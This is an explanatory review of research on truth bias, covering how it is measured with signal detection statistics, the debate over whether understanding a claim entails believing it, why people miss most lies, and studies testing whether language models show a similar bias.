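# Truth bias in people and language models, and what it means for misinformation and trust in AI

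## What is truth bias, and how is it measured?

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true, or speakers honest, whether or not they are. For example, a visitor who asks a passer-by when a museum closes may plan her afternoon around the answer without any evidence that the passer-by knows. This usually works out well because most people answer such questions honestly, but the same trust leaves her vulnerable to a caller who falsely claims to be from her bank. Researchers have studied truth bias in people for about forty years and have more recently looked for it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The strength of the bias affects how easily people believe false claims and how far they can rely on AI to check claims for them.

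Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks coined the term "truth bias" in the 1980s while studying deception between dating partners. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine traces the term to their 1986 paper and defines it as a tendency to "actively believe or passively presume" that another person is being honest. Believing and presuming are rather different states of mind. The visitor at the museum is presuming. She is in what Levine calls the truth default, in which, he writes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the idea of not believing "does not even come to mind". She stays in that state until something prompts her to consider that a message might be false.

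Asking participants whether someone is lying ends the truth default, because it raises the possibility. People still tend to lean towards "honest". In Levine's first deception experiment, which he ran with McCornack, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious stayed truth-biased. Truth bias can therefore persist after the truth default ends, and a count of "honest" answers in a laboratory measures only the bias.

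Lie bias, the reverse of truth bias, is judging speakers dishonest more than half the time when half of them are honest. Levine reports never seeing it in his own data, but it does occur. In *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), 51 adults played a game in small groups, taking turns to state a true or false opinion while the others judged it. There were £50 prizes for the most believable speaker and the most accurate judge. Half the statements were lies, and the players judged only 46.7% of all statements true. They were right about 57.1% of the lies and 51.1% of the truths.

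Truth bias and lie bias are both forms of response bias, a tendency to favour one answer that is independent of the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. For example, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) cites research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones.

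### Honesty, truth and going along

Studies of truth bias often don't separate judging whether a speaker is honest from judging whether a claim is true. A speaker is honest if she believes what she is saying, but she can still be mistaken, and a liar can say something true by accident. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, for example, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight language models whether the writer of a hotel review was lying. But they defined truth bias as the likelihood of believing a statement true, and a reviewer who never visited the hotel may still describe it correctly.

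The remaining task hardly involves judgment. Suppose someone asks why the museum's director resigned last spring, when she did not resign. A listener who offers three plausible reasons has accepted the false assumption while answering. Nobody asked him to judge whether it was true, so researchers have no "true" or "false" answer to count. Instead, they check whether his reply corrects the assumption. The truth default should also matter most in this task, since nothing in the question prompts doubt.

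### What it means for a language model to accept a claim

Developers first train a language model to predict text on a very large body of writing. They then train it to answer people, in a stage called post-training, where it learns to imitate example dialogues and to produce the kind of answer that people or other AI systems prefer. When a user types a prompt, the model splits it into words or parts of words, computes an internal state for each through several dozen layers, and generates its answer from the state at the last position. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

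A model accepts a claim, in the behavioural sense, if it labels the claim true or the speaker honest when asked, or if it bases its answer on the claim without being asked to judge it. This definition describes output and leaves open whether the model believes anything, because a model's answers may not reflect the information in its internal states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six models, before and after post-training, with what simple classifiers called probes could read from those states. On true and false statements, some of them negated, the probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model. Before post-training, several of the models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. A model that wrongly answers "true" may therefore still have an internal signal that the statement is false.

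Probes are imperfect too. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) examined 16 openly available models and found that common probing methods transfer poorly, and in some settings do worse than asking the model directly. They also found a third kind of internal signal, for statements that the model's training doesn't establish as either true or false, which a forced choice between "true" and "false" can't capture. Counting a model's answers is a cruder measure, but researchers also count people's answers, so the two can be compared.

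### Four percentages

Most studies report some or all of four measures, which Barkett and colleagues write out as simple fractions:

- Overall accuracy = (truths called true + lies called lies) / all statements
- Share judged true = statements called true / all statements
- Accuracy on truths = truths called true / all truths
- Accuracy on lies = lies called lies / all lies

Suppose a judge hears 50 truths and 50 lies, and calls 45 of the truths and 35 of the lies true. His accuracy is 90% on truths (45 of 50) but only 30% on lies (15 of 50). He calls 80% of all the statements true, and his overall accuracy is 60%.

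In a balanced set like this one, a share judged true above 50% indicates a truth bias, and it goes together with better accuracy on truths than on lies as a matter of arithmetic:

share judged true = 50% + ½ × (accuracy on truths − accuracy on lies)

For this judge, that is 50% + ½ × (90% − 30%) = 80%. Levine calls the gap between the two accuracies the veracity effect. The gap arises because the judge often says "true", which is correct whenever the statement is true, and it doesn't mean the judge is especially good at recognising honesty.

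### Separating ability from leaning

An overall accuracy of 60% could come from a judge with some skill and a strong leaning toward one answer, or from one with less skill and no leaning. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study the perception of faint signals, separates skill from leaning. It assumes that truths seem somewhat more believable to the judge than lies on average, but that believability varies within each group, forming two overlapping bell curves. The judge answers "true" whenever a statement's believability exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

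Two numbers then describe him. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A judge who cannot tell truths from lies has a d′ of 0. The criterion measure, c, is the distance of his line from the neutral point where the curves cross. Let H be the hit rate, here the share of truths he calls true, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of lies he calls true. Then

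d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, and z(84%) is about 1. For the judge above, H is 90% and F is 70%, with z-values of 1.28 and 0.52. His d′ is about 0.76 and his c about −0.90. The minus sign means that his line sits far to the lenient side, so that even rather unconvincing statements pass. If he kept the same d′ but moved his line to the neutral point, he would get about 65% of the truths and 65% of the lies right. The leaning costs him five points of accuracy in this set.

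People in experiments are far less lenient than this invented judge, and also worse at telling truths from lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 24,483 people who judged strangers' honesty without special aids or training. These judges called 55 to 57% of statements true, depending on how one averages the studies, and their mean d′ was 0.24. Their average accuracies, 61% on truths and 48% on lies, imply a c of roughly −0.17. Across the studies, percentage correct and d′ had a correlation of 0.988, so plain percentages are adequate when the bias is mild and truths and lies are equally common. Signal detection measures are more useful when the bias is strong or the mix is uneven.

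The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. When they are not, d′ shifts with the judge's leaning. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three language models over 168,000 trials of factual discrimination. The ratio of the two widths, which should be 1, was between 0.52 and 0.63 in models trained to follow instructions, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory. A small difference in d′ between a person and a model is therefore weak evidence that one is better at telling truths from falsehoods. The formula also fails when a judge's answers are extreme. For example, a model that calls every true statement true has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to each total, so that 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5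 out of 51.

The sign of c is also easy to misread, because it depends on what counts as a hit. If a hit is a truth called true, a negative c means truth bias. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* follows the same convention for judgments of claims. In *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, a hit is a lie called a lie, so a positive c means truth bias. Positive values also mean truth bias in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, which reports 0.12 for young adults and 0.44 for older ones. Wright and colleagues also count lies called lies as hits, but they describe a negative c as truth bias. Their formula implies the opposite, and so do their results, since their players had a slightly negative c and leaned towards answering "lie".

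### When the mix of truths and lies changes

Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, 343 heard exactly as many lies as truths. Ordinary life seldom offers that mix. The share of true or honest statements in a set is its base rate, and overall accuracy depends on it in a simple way. Out of every 100 statements, suppose a share p is honest. The judge gets his usual fraction of those right, and his usual fraction of the remaining lies, so

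accuracy = (p × accuracy on truths) + ((1 − p) × accuracy on lies)

Hee Sun Park and Levine published this as a model of deception experiments in 2001. When nine statements in ten are honest, the judge from the example scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. When only one in ten is honest, he scores 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%, even though his accuracy on honest statements and his accuracy on lies are unchanged.

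| Share of statements that are honest | Share he calls true | His accuracy | Accuracy with the same d′ and no leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 88% | 84% | 65% |

The bottom row shows why judging more than 50% of statements true counts as a bias only when half the statements are honest. When 90% are honest, this very lenient judge calls 88% of all statements true, which is close to the actual share, so it appears unbiased.

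The formula assumes that a judge's accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies each stay the same when the share of honest messages, or base rate, changes. That seems about right for people who do not know the base rate. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied it in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages in each experiment, both for people in the conversation and for people watching it. A judge who knows the base rate ought to adjust their criterion. Laubrock gave language models a base rate in a different task, deciding whether a person or an AI had written a text. Models without post-training adjusted their answers less than the stated odds warranted, and most post-trained models adjusted them more. Results from a balanced test therefore may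 not apply to a model that has been told the base rate.

A truth bias can therefore be sensible where most statements are true and harmful where they are not. It improves the accuracy of the judge in the table once more than about 58% of the statements he hears are honest, and Levine argues that the share in everyday conversation is well above that. But accuracy is an incomplete guide to how strong the bias should be. If 90% of statements are honest, someone who believes all of them will be right 90% of the time, compared with the judge's 84%, but will never catch a lie. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a missed lie does. Overall accuracy ignores this harm, counting doubting a friend's true story and wiring money to a swindler as one error each.

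## Does understanding a claim mean believing it first?

If most of what people hear is true, believing it by default is a sensible habit that they could drop when circumstances change. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that it is more than a habit, because nobody can understand a claim without believing it, at least for a moment. He thought disbelief comes later and takes effort. If he is right, warning people that a claim is false won't stop them from believing it at first, and interrupting them before they reject it may leave them believing it.

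Gilbert named this model after Spinoza and its rival after Descartes. In the Cartesian model, a listener understands a claim without taking a position on it, then assesses it and either accepts or rejects it. In the Spinozan model, understanding the claim includes accepting it. If she then finds it true, she has nothing more to do, but if she finds it false, she has to undo her acceptance. In *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza*, Lin notes difficulties in Spinoza's own argument that every idea involves affirmation. The psychological model doesn't depend on that argument, because it makes predictions about behaviour.

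To explain the difference, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compared the mind to a library with millions of books, only a few of them fiction. A Cartesian librarian reads each book and then puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction. A Spinozan librarian saves work by tagging only the fiction. Once they have read everything, both can sort the books at a glance, and a visitor asking about them could not tell which system the library uses. But if someone slips an unread copy of *War of the Worlds* onto the shelf, it has no tag, so the Cartesian librarian says she doesn't know yet, while the Spinozan librarian says it is nonfiction. Cartesian and Spinozan minds would likewise reach the same verdicts if they had time to finish assessing a claim, so Gilbert and his colleagues had to interrupt people before they finished.

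### Interrupting people as they learn

In the first experiment, 35 students tried to learn what they thought were Hopi words. A computer showed them sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. After a pause, it usually showed the word "true" or "false". The experimenters had invented the words, so the students could tell whether a sentence was true only from this verdict. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the verdict appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

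In another experiment, 20 women watched videos of 16 smiling men, and a word on the screen labeled each man's happiness as true or false. This time the interruption was a tone they had to classify as high or low. They then saw eight of the faces again and said which men had really been happy.

| Item | Correct without interruption | Correct with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True word meanings | 55% | 58% |
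| False word meanings | 55% | 35% |
| Genuine smiles | 60% | 65% |
| Fake smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interruption hardly affected memory for the true items but badly damaged memory for the false ones, as the Spinozan model predicts. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, though. Each student in the word experiment saw only two interrupted false sentences. Interruption reduced correct answers on false sentences by 20 percentage points, but it raised "true" answers by only 12 points, an increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

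The face experiment also tested whether a warning helps. Half the time, the word "true" or "false" came before the face instead of after it. If people could choose to start from disbelief, the warning should have helped them, but it made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues inferred that people may have little voluntary control over their initial acceptance. This was a weak test, however, because the analysis included only 18 women, and each saw just one interrupted fake smile where the word came first.

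In the last experiment, the researchers dropped the interruption and had 30 students learn facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. The students then judged statements about glarks, some of which they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier without judging them. Speed-reading raised their accuracy on true statements from 91.6% to 95.9% but lowered it on false ones from 83.1% to 75.5%. Judging a statement the first time improved accuracy the second time, so exposure alone wasn't enough to mislead. But a student who has already judged a statement can remember her answer, while one who has only speed-read it may just find it familiar, which can make a claim seem truer.

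### False details in crime reports

Believing that a twyrin is a doctor has no consequences. *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested whether false information also affects decisions. Participants acted as a trial judge and read two crime reports that crawled across a screen. They knew that black text was true and red text was false. The false details made the crime seem worse in one report and milder in the other. Half of the participants also had to watch digits stream below the false details and press a button whenever a 5 appeared.

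Each participant then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, distracted readers gave an average of 11.15 years when the false details made the crime worse and 5.83 years when they made it milder. The same source reports averages of 7.03 and 6.03 years for readers without the digit task. So details that everyone knew were false changed the average sentence by more than five years among distracted readers and by one year among the others. Distracted readers also remembered more of the false details as true, though they remembered the true details no worse.

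Twenty-five years later, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), working in Brussels, found a different pattern in *The Power of the Truth Bias*. They played the reports in French to 74 students, with one voice reading the true details and another the false ones. Half of the students counted forms of the verb *avoir* ("to have") as they listened. The false details swayed both groups by roughly half a standard deviation (0.48 with the counting task and 0.57 without it). A second experiment, with 43 students, went back to coloured text and the digit 5, and the effects were larger, at 1.35 and 1.00. Neither experiment showed a reliable difference between distracted and undistracted students.

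True statements outnumbered false ones in these reports, as they had in 1993, so participants might have assumed that any detail they remembered was probably true. A third experiment used equal numbers of each, and the bias remained with or without distraction, which ruled out this explanation.

These results suggest that the truth bias is stronger than Gilbert's experiments implied, because attentive people who know which details are false still use them. They also weaken his explanation. If the bias comes from running out of time or attention for a second step, people with plenty of both should do much better. Pantazi and colleagues suggest familiarity as a possible cause, because a detail people have met before feels true when it comes up again. This fits their first experiment, where students who mistook a new, unfamiliar statement for one from the reports called it false more often than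 true. The second experiment is less conclusive about distraction, since the distracted group got only 18% of the digit trials right, and it is hard to know how much attention they gave to the task.

### Guessing instead of believing

Forgetting could also explain the face experiment more simply. Without interruption, the women called 60% of the genuine smiles and 35% of the fake ones genuine. With interruption, they called 65% of each kind genuine. Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, fell from about 0.64 to zero. Women who had completely forgotten the verdicts and guessed "genuine" about two times in three would have produced the same numbers, whether or not they had believed anything while watching the faces.

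Gilbert and colleagues looked for signs of guessing in the word experiment. The final test included sentences that the students had never seen. When students failed to spot that one of these was new, they more often called it false (8% of the unseen sentences) than true (3%). Uncertainty might also have slowed their answers about interrupted sentences, but they answered no more slowly about those than about the rest. However, students could have guessed "false" for unfamiliar sentences and "true" for familiar ones whose verdict they had forgotten. In 2013, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder raised the broader worry that a tendency to guess "true" had contaminated the evidence for the Spinozan model, as the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false* explains.

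One way to reduce guessing is to let people say that they don't know. Street and Richardson (2015) did this in *Descartes Versus Spinoza* and found that the truth bias appeared when people had to choose between "true" and "false" but not when they could also indicate indecision. Street's doctoral thesis, *Lie Detection* (2013), describes an experiment of this kind in detail. Forty-five people each watched 18 videos of speakers describing people they said they had met in a foreign country, which half of the speakers had never visited. The viewers held down a key throughout each video to show what they currently thought.

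Viewers who could only choose between "lie" and "truth" leaned towards truth from the start, with a bias of 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. For viewers who also had an "unsure" key, the bias in their "lie" and "truth" answers was 0.12, which was not reliably different from zero. The data were only 1.6 times as likely if this group had no bias as if it had one, so the experiment doesn't establish that the bias disappeared. The use of the "unsure" key is more telling, because it fell from about 35% of responses early in a video to 17% near the end. This is the Cartesian sequence, in which people begin undecided and then form a judgment.

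A defender of the Spinozan model could reply that these viewers had enough spare attention to start doubting almost at once, which would hide their initial belief. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, therefore brought back the interrupting tone. They showed about 80 students silent eight-second clips of speakers, each followed by the word "Lie" or "Truth", and later tested their memory of the verdicts. Students who had to answer "lie" or "truth" called 47% of the speakers truthful without interruption and 56% with it. Among students who could also answer "unsure", the figures were 48% and 51% after excluding the unsure answers, and the difference was not significant. These students answered "unsure" only 10% of the time, but having the option removed most of the effect.

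In Street and Kingstone's "informed Cartesian" account, people start with no belief either way. If they have to answer before they have made up their minds, they guess from what they know about the situation. Because people tell the truth in most situations, the guess is usually that a claim is true. Someone who expects lies should lean toward disbelief, as police officers often do when they judge suspects.

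Some results in Street's thesis don't fit this account well. When viewers answered after the whole video, adding an "unsure" option made the truth bias larger, because it drew answers away from "lie". Telling viewers that 80% of the speakers would lie did not reduce the truth bias in their final answers. Forced choice cannot fully explain Gilbert's word experiment either, because the students could answer "no information" or "never seen". When Street repeated that experiment, people were especially likely to forget having seen the interrupted false sentences. He concluded that forgetting could explain the results better, and that the design was a poor test of either model.

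### Plausibility and prior knowledge

Gilbert used invented words so that nobody could judge the sentences from experience. Outside the laboratory, people can usually tell whether a claim is likely, even if it is new to them. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook more false ones for true than true ones for false, as Gilbert had found. The pattern reversed for implausible statements. The same researchers, with Sabine Topf, made this challenge to Gilbert's theory again in a longer paper, *Plausibility matters* (2022).

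This reversal is hard to explain if people initially believe every claim. A Spinozan might point out that in Gilbert's design each sentence stays on the screen for eight seconds before the verdict. That may be long enough for someone to accept an implausible claim and then reject it. If the verdict is "true", they have to change their mind again, and the interruption could prevent that. This reply makes the model consistent with the reversal, but also much less important. If people can reject a claim on plausibility alone within a few seconds, their initial belief has little influence on what they think afterwards.

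Prior knowledge also protects people from believing false claims. In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009), titled in reply to Gilbert's paper, Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann argued that background knowledge lets readers check claims quickly and with little effort. For example, the Psychonomic Society reports that people easily recognise "soft soap is edible" as false, even when distracted. Mayo (2019) concludes in *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, a review of such research, that people have spontaneous ways of rejecting information, which may protect them from disinformation.

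Some statements are also more informative than others when they turn out to be false. Someone who hears that "Amy is liberal" is false can simply remember that Amy is conservative. Someone who hears that "a twyrin is a doctor" is false has no such replacement, so she must remember both the claim and that it is false. If she forgets that it is false, she is left with the original claim. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) is among the papers that link the difficulty of representing a falsehood to how informative it is. Gilbert's use of invented words therefore made a truth bias unusually likely.

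### Mandelbaum's defence

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defended the Spinozan model in detail in *Thinking is Believing* (2014), relying partly on Gilbert's finding that people remember truths and falsehoods differently, and partly on reaction times. People take longer to process "The star is not above the cross" than "The star is above the cross". The delay is what one would expect if they must first accept that the star is above the cross and then undo that belief, and Mandelbaum called this finding "a theoretical coup for the Spinozan". Street and Kingstone answer that the negative sentence is less informative. It leaves open where the star is, so it is harder to picture, whatever the listener believes.

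Gilbert and colleagues also compared understanding to perception. A driver who sees what looks like oil on a desert road believes it is oil, and only afterwards realises it is a mirage. Waiting to check everything she saw would be dangerous. If the ability to understand speech grew out of the ability to perceive, understanding might work in the same way. This makes the Spinozan model more plausible, but it doesn't show that language inherited the tendency to believe first.

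*Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, a more recent statement of the Spinozan case, points out that participants in the crime-report study misremembered the false details as true and also used them as premises when choosing a prison term. This is good evidence that they believed the details when they chose the term, but they chose it after they had finished reading. A Cartesian reader who understood a red statement without believing it, and then forgot that it was red, would have chosen the same term. To separate the two models, an experiment would have to detect belief at the moment of comprehension, and none of Gilbert's did so directly.

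Defenders could say that this early belief is unconscious, so a person who presses "unsure" still holds it. Street and Kingstone reply that Gilbert's own evidence also consists of people's explicit answers. If such answers can't reveal what people believe, they can't support the Spinozan model either. Defenders could also restrict the model to isolated written sentences, but Gilbert presented it as a theory of how the mind is built and applied it to lie detection and even vision.

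Part of the disagreement is about the word "belief". If holding a claim in mind for a fraction of a second counts as believing it, the Spinozan model becomes very difficult to refute but explains much less about gullibility. A stronger version, in which this state lasts and guides decisions unless people make an effort to remove it, would matter in practice, but experiments support it only under certain conditions. People tend to treat a claim as true when it is plausible, when they know little about the subject, and when they have forgotten that it was marked false. Having to answer "true" or "false" strengthens the tendency. This tendency is enough for Levine's truth default, which doesn't require active belief.

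Even if people don't automatically believe what they understand, they can find it hard to set a falsehood aside. The undistracted students in Brussels knew which voice was giving them false details, but those details still shifted their judgments of the offenders. In their last experiment, Pantazi and colleagues found that the truth bias was much weaker when people were given the statements as a list rather than as a story. Most laboratory studies use lists, so they may underestimate how much a false detail can influence someone who encounters it in a news report or in testimony.

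## Why do people miss most lies?

In experiments, people catch slightly fewer than half of the lies they are asked to pick out. The main evidence is Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review, which pooled 206 documents written between 1941 and 2005, 73 of them unpublished. In total, 24,483 judges heard 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 strangers, who spoke for just under a minute. The judges correctly identified 61% of truths and 48% of lies, an average of about 54%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

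Judges caught 48% of the lies, but that figure overstates their skill because they also called 39% of the truths lies. They were only nine percentage points more likely to answer "lie" when they heard a lie than when they heard a truth. Groups that caught more lies also tended to recognize fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53), so the studies differed more in how suspicious their judges were than in how well those judges could tell lies from truths.

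Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people, and that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Bond and DePaulo later looked for exceptionally good lie detectors. The best scored about 75%, but the luckiest person in such a large group could score that well by guessing (Science News, *Lie defectives*).

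### Weak signs of lying

People might miss lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because the signs of lying are weak. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared these explanations. Many people say that liars avoid eye contact, which is false. But the study found that people's actual judgments follow the more informative signs, whatever they say they rely on. People miss lies mainly because even these signs are weak.

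*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 88 behavioural cues, such as gestures and pauses. For the median cue, liars and truth-tellers differed by a tenth of a standard deviation, so their bell curves overlapped by 96%. A judge who relied on one such cue, with the best possible cutoff, would be right about 52% of the time.

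Bond and DePaulo suggest that lying leaves little trace because most liars feel little guilt. Most lies are small, and the people who tell them find them easy to justify, so they don't match the common image of a liar as anxious and ashamed. An honest person who badly needs to be believed may look much more anxious. In their review, speakers with a strong motive to be believed did look more deceptive.

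Cues also combine into a general impression, which Levine calls demeanour. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), he notes that an honest autistic person may seem deceptive, while a confident extrovert may seem honest when lying. People detect lies a few points better than chance, which he attributes to a small number of people who lie very badly. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* tested the related claim that accuracy depends on who is speaking. Its analysis of more than 45,000 judgments, with several messages from each speaker, did not support that claim. Some lies may be obvious even though the people who tell them usually lie well.

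What people say is more useful for detecting lies than their body language. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) point out in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* that most verbal cues, such as giving more details, are signs of truthfulness. Verschuere and colleagues therefore told people to judge stories only by how detailed they were. In one of their nine studies, four interviewers questioned 44 people, scored each story for detail from 0 to 10, and believed those that scored at least six. They correctly judged 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies.

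That was a small study, and the gains were smaller when the rule was compared with using several cues at once. Accuracy was 59% with the rule and 54% with several cues in one comparison, and 66% and 59% in another. Levine objects to the rule because honest people can have poor memories. He says he lacks visual memory himself and could not honestly give a visually detailed description of something he had seen.

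### How truth-default theory explains it

Participants in these experiments knew that some speakers might be lying. Levine's truth-default theory also covers people to whom that possibility hasn't occurred. It starts from the premise that people are honest unless they have a reason to lie, and that they can usually achieve their goals by telling the truth.

The theory also predicts that a few people tell most of the lies. *A few prolific liars in Japan* (Daiku, Serota and Levine, 2021) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults, who reported how often they had lied in the past 24 hours. About 60% said they had not lied, and 5.3% of respondents told half of the reported lies. Among 305 Japanese students, 37% reported no lies, while the 11% who reported six or more told 59% of the total.

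With only one day's count, it's impossible to tell whether someone lies habitually or lied unusually often that day, so in a later study more than 630 people kept diaries for three months. They recorded 116,336 lies. According to UAB News (2021), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, about three-quarters of the participants averaged no more than two lies a day, about 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% averaged more than 15.

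All these figures depend on people counting their own lies honestly and accurately. Half of the Japanese students had little confidence in their counts, although the pattern was similar when they were excluded. The surveys also count lies per person, not the share of statements that are lies. Two lies a day would be a tiny share of what most people say, which supports Levine's view that people are usually right to believe others. But the average is a poor guide for someone whose business partner is among the 1% who lie most.

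Listeners leave the truth default only when something triggers suspicion. They may notice that the speaker has a motive to lie, hear something that contradicts what they know, or receive a warning from someone else. If the trigger is strong enough, they look for evidence, and may then decide that the speaker is lying or honest, or remain unsure.

Levine expects people to catch almost no lies unless something makes them suspicious. His favourite example, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), comes from psychology experiments in which a research assistant pretends to be another participant. Real participants almost never suspect it, so their accuracy is "near zero, not 54%". Clare also reports, in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (2014), that people in typical deception experiments seldom judge honesty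 unless the researchers prompt them. If Levine and Clare are right, the laboratory figure of 48% overstates how many lies people catch as they hear them in ordinary life.

Suspicion alone doesn't make people better at telling lies from truths. Levine found that warned participants caught more lies but also doubted more truths, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defend their own experiments, in which distrust made people less accurate. In the second experiment, distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars by about two standard deviations. Stel and her colleagues partly blamed false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine replies that useless cues should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it, and he suspects that the speakers were unusual. His explanation is plausible because a small set of speakers can easily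 include several honest people who look shifty.

People usually discover lies later, from something other than the liar's behaviour. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they found out. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence, a conflict with something they knew, or a confession. Few had noticed anything in the liar's behaviour. The students could describe only lies they had discovered, so the study can't show how many they missed.

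### Street's adaptive account

Chris Street, whose experiments with an "unsure" key challenged Gilbert, thinks people have no default judgment. In *ALIED* (2015), short for "Adaptive Lie Detector", he argues that they make informed guesses by combining evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail, with knowledge of the setting, such as how often salespeople lie. The less they learn from the statement, the more they rely on the setting.

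Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, a joint comparison of their theories, describe this as Bayesian reasoning. In Bayesian terms,

odds of honesty after a cue = odds before it × (how common the cue is among truth-tellers / how common it is among liars)

Suppose 80% of speakers in a setting are honest, so the odds that a given speaker is honest are 4 to 1. If he hesitates, and hesitation is twice as common among liars, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so he is still probably honest. In a setting where only 20% are honest, the odds after the same hesitation are 1 to 8. Suppose instead that a receipt contradicts his story, and such contradictions are 20 times as common among liars. The odds that he is honest are then 1 to 5 in the first setting and 1 to 80 in the second, so a sensible judge would call him a liar in both.

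Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested this pattern with 80 participants. They invented a trivia game whose players had all denied cheating. They taught participants about four behaviours and how often players who showed each one were telling the truth. For example, a player with a higher-pitched voice might be honest 30% of the time. They then told half the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and told the other half that it was so hard that most must have cheated.

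When a behaviour was equally common among liars and truth-tellers, participants judged 67% of the denials true if the game was easy and 41% if it was difficult. The game's difficulty made less difference when the behaviour was more informative. So participants relied most on the setting when they had little other evidence of whether someone was lying.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The theories often predict the same behaviour. Both predict that people in honest settings will believe most of what they hear, and that strong evidence will change their minds. The experiments in which Levine and colleagues varied the share of honest speakers don't show which theory is right either. Accuracy rose with that share (with an average correlation of 0.61), as it would if people had a constant truth bias. But it would also rise if people were making informed guesses and didn't know that the share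 had changed.

A dishonest setting is a better test, because Street predicts a lie bias there if cues are poor, while Levine expects suspicion to weaken the truth bias but seldom reverse it. The 41% result supports Street, as does the lie bias of police officers. But viewers in Street's thesis stayed truth-biased despite a warning that most speakers would lie, which supports Levine. Those viewers watched real people tell stories. Participants in the trivia experiment saw only a player number and a description of one behaviour, so they had little besides the setting to judge by.

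Levine could also say that a game too hard to win honestly is a trigger. Street objects that the theory's list of triggers is open-ended, so any judgment that someone is lying can count as evidence that a trigger occurred. This is a serious weakness unless researchers name the triggers before they run an experiment.

Truth-default theory has stronger support when nobody has raised the question of honesty. Participants who never wonder whether the person beside them works for the experimenter don't appear to be weighing cues against the setting. Street's theory mainly explains how people reach a judgment, and these participants may not be making one. Both theories could therefore be right if Levine's describes people before they become suspicious and Street's describes how they decide afterwards. Researchers could test this by placing people in a dishonest setting without asking about honesty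 and recording whether they check what they hear.

### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier rejects the idea that people believe by default. His *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) argues that people would be badly adapted if they readily accepted harmful messages. It builds on *Epistemic Vigilance*, in which Sperber, Clément and colleagues argued that communication remains worthwhile only because listeners can protect themselves from misinformation. Listeners compare a message with what they already believe, and consider whether its source is competent and means them well. Mercier writes in *Not Born Yesterday*, as quoted in a *Book Review* of it, that "by default we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas".

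Elizabeth Fricker's theory is that listeners monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty. *Deception detection research*, a philosophical paper, argues against this theory using findings on how poorly people detect lies. If people who are trying to spot lies are right only 54% of the time, casually monitoring a speaker's manner would give them very little protection.

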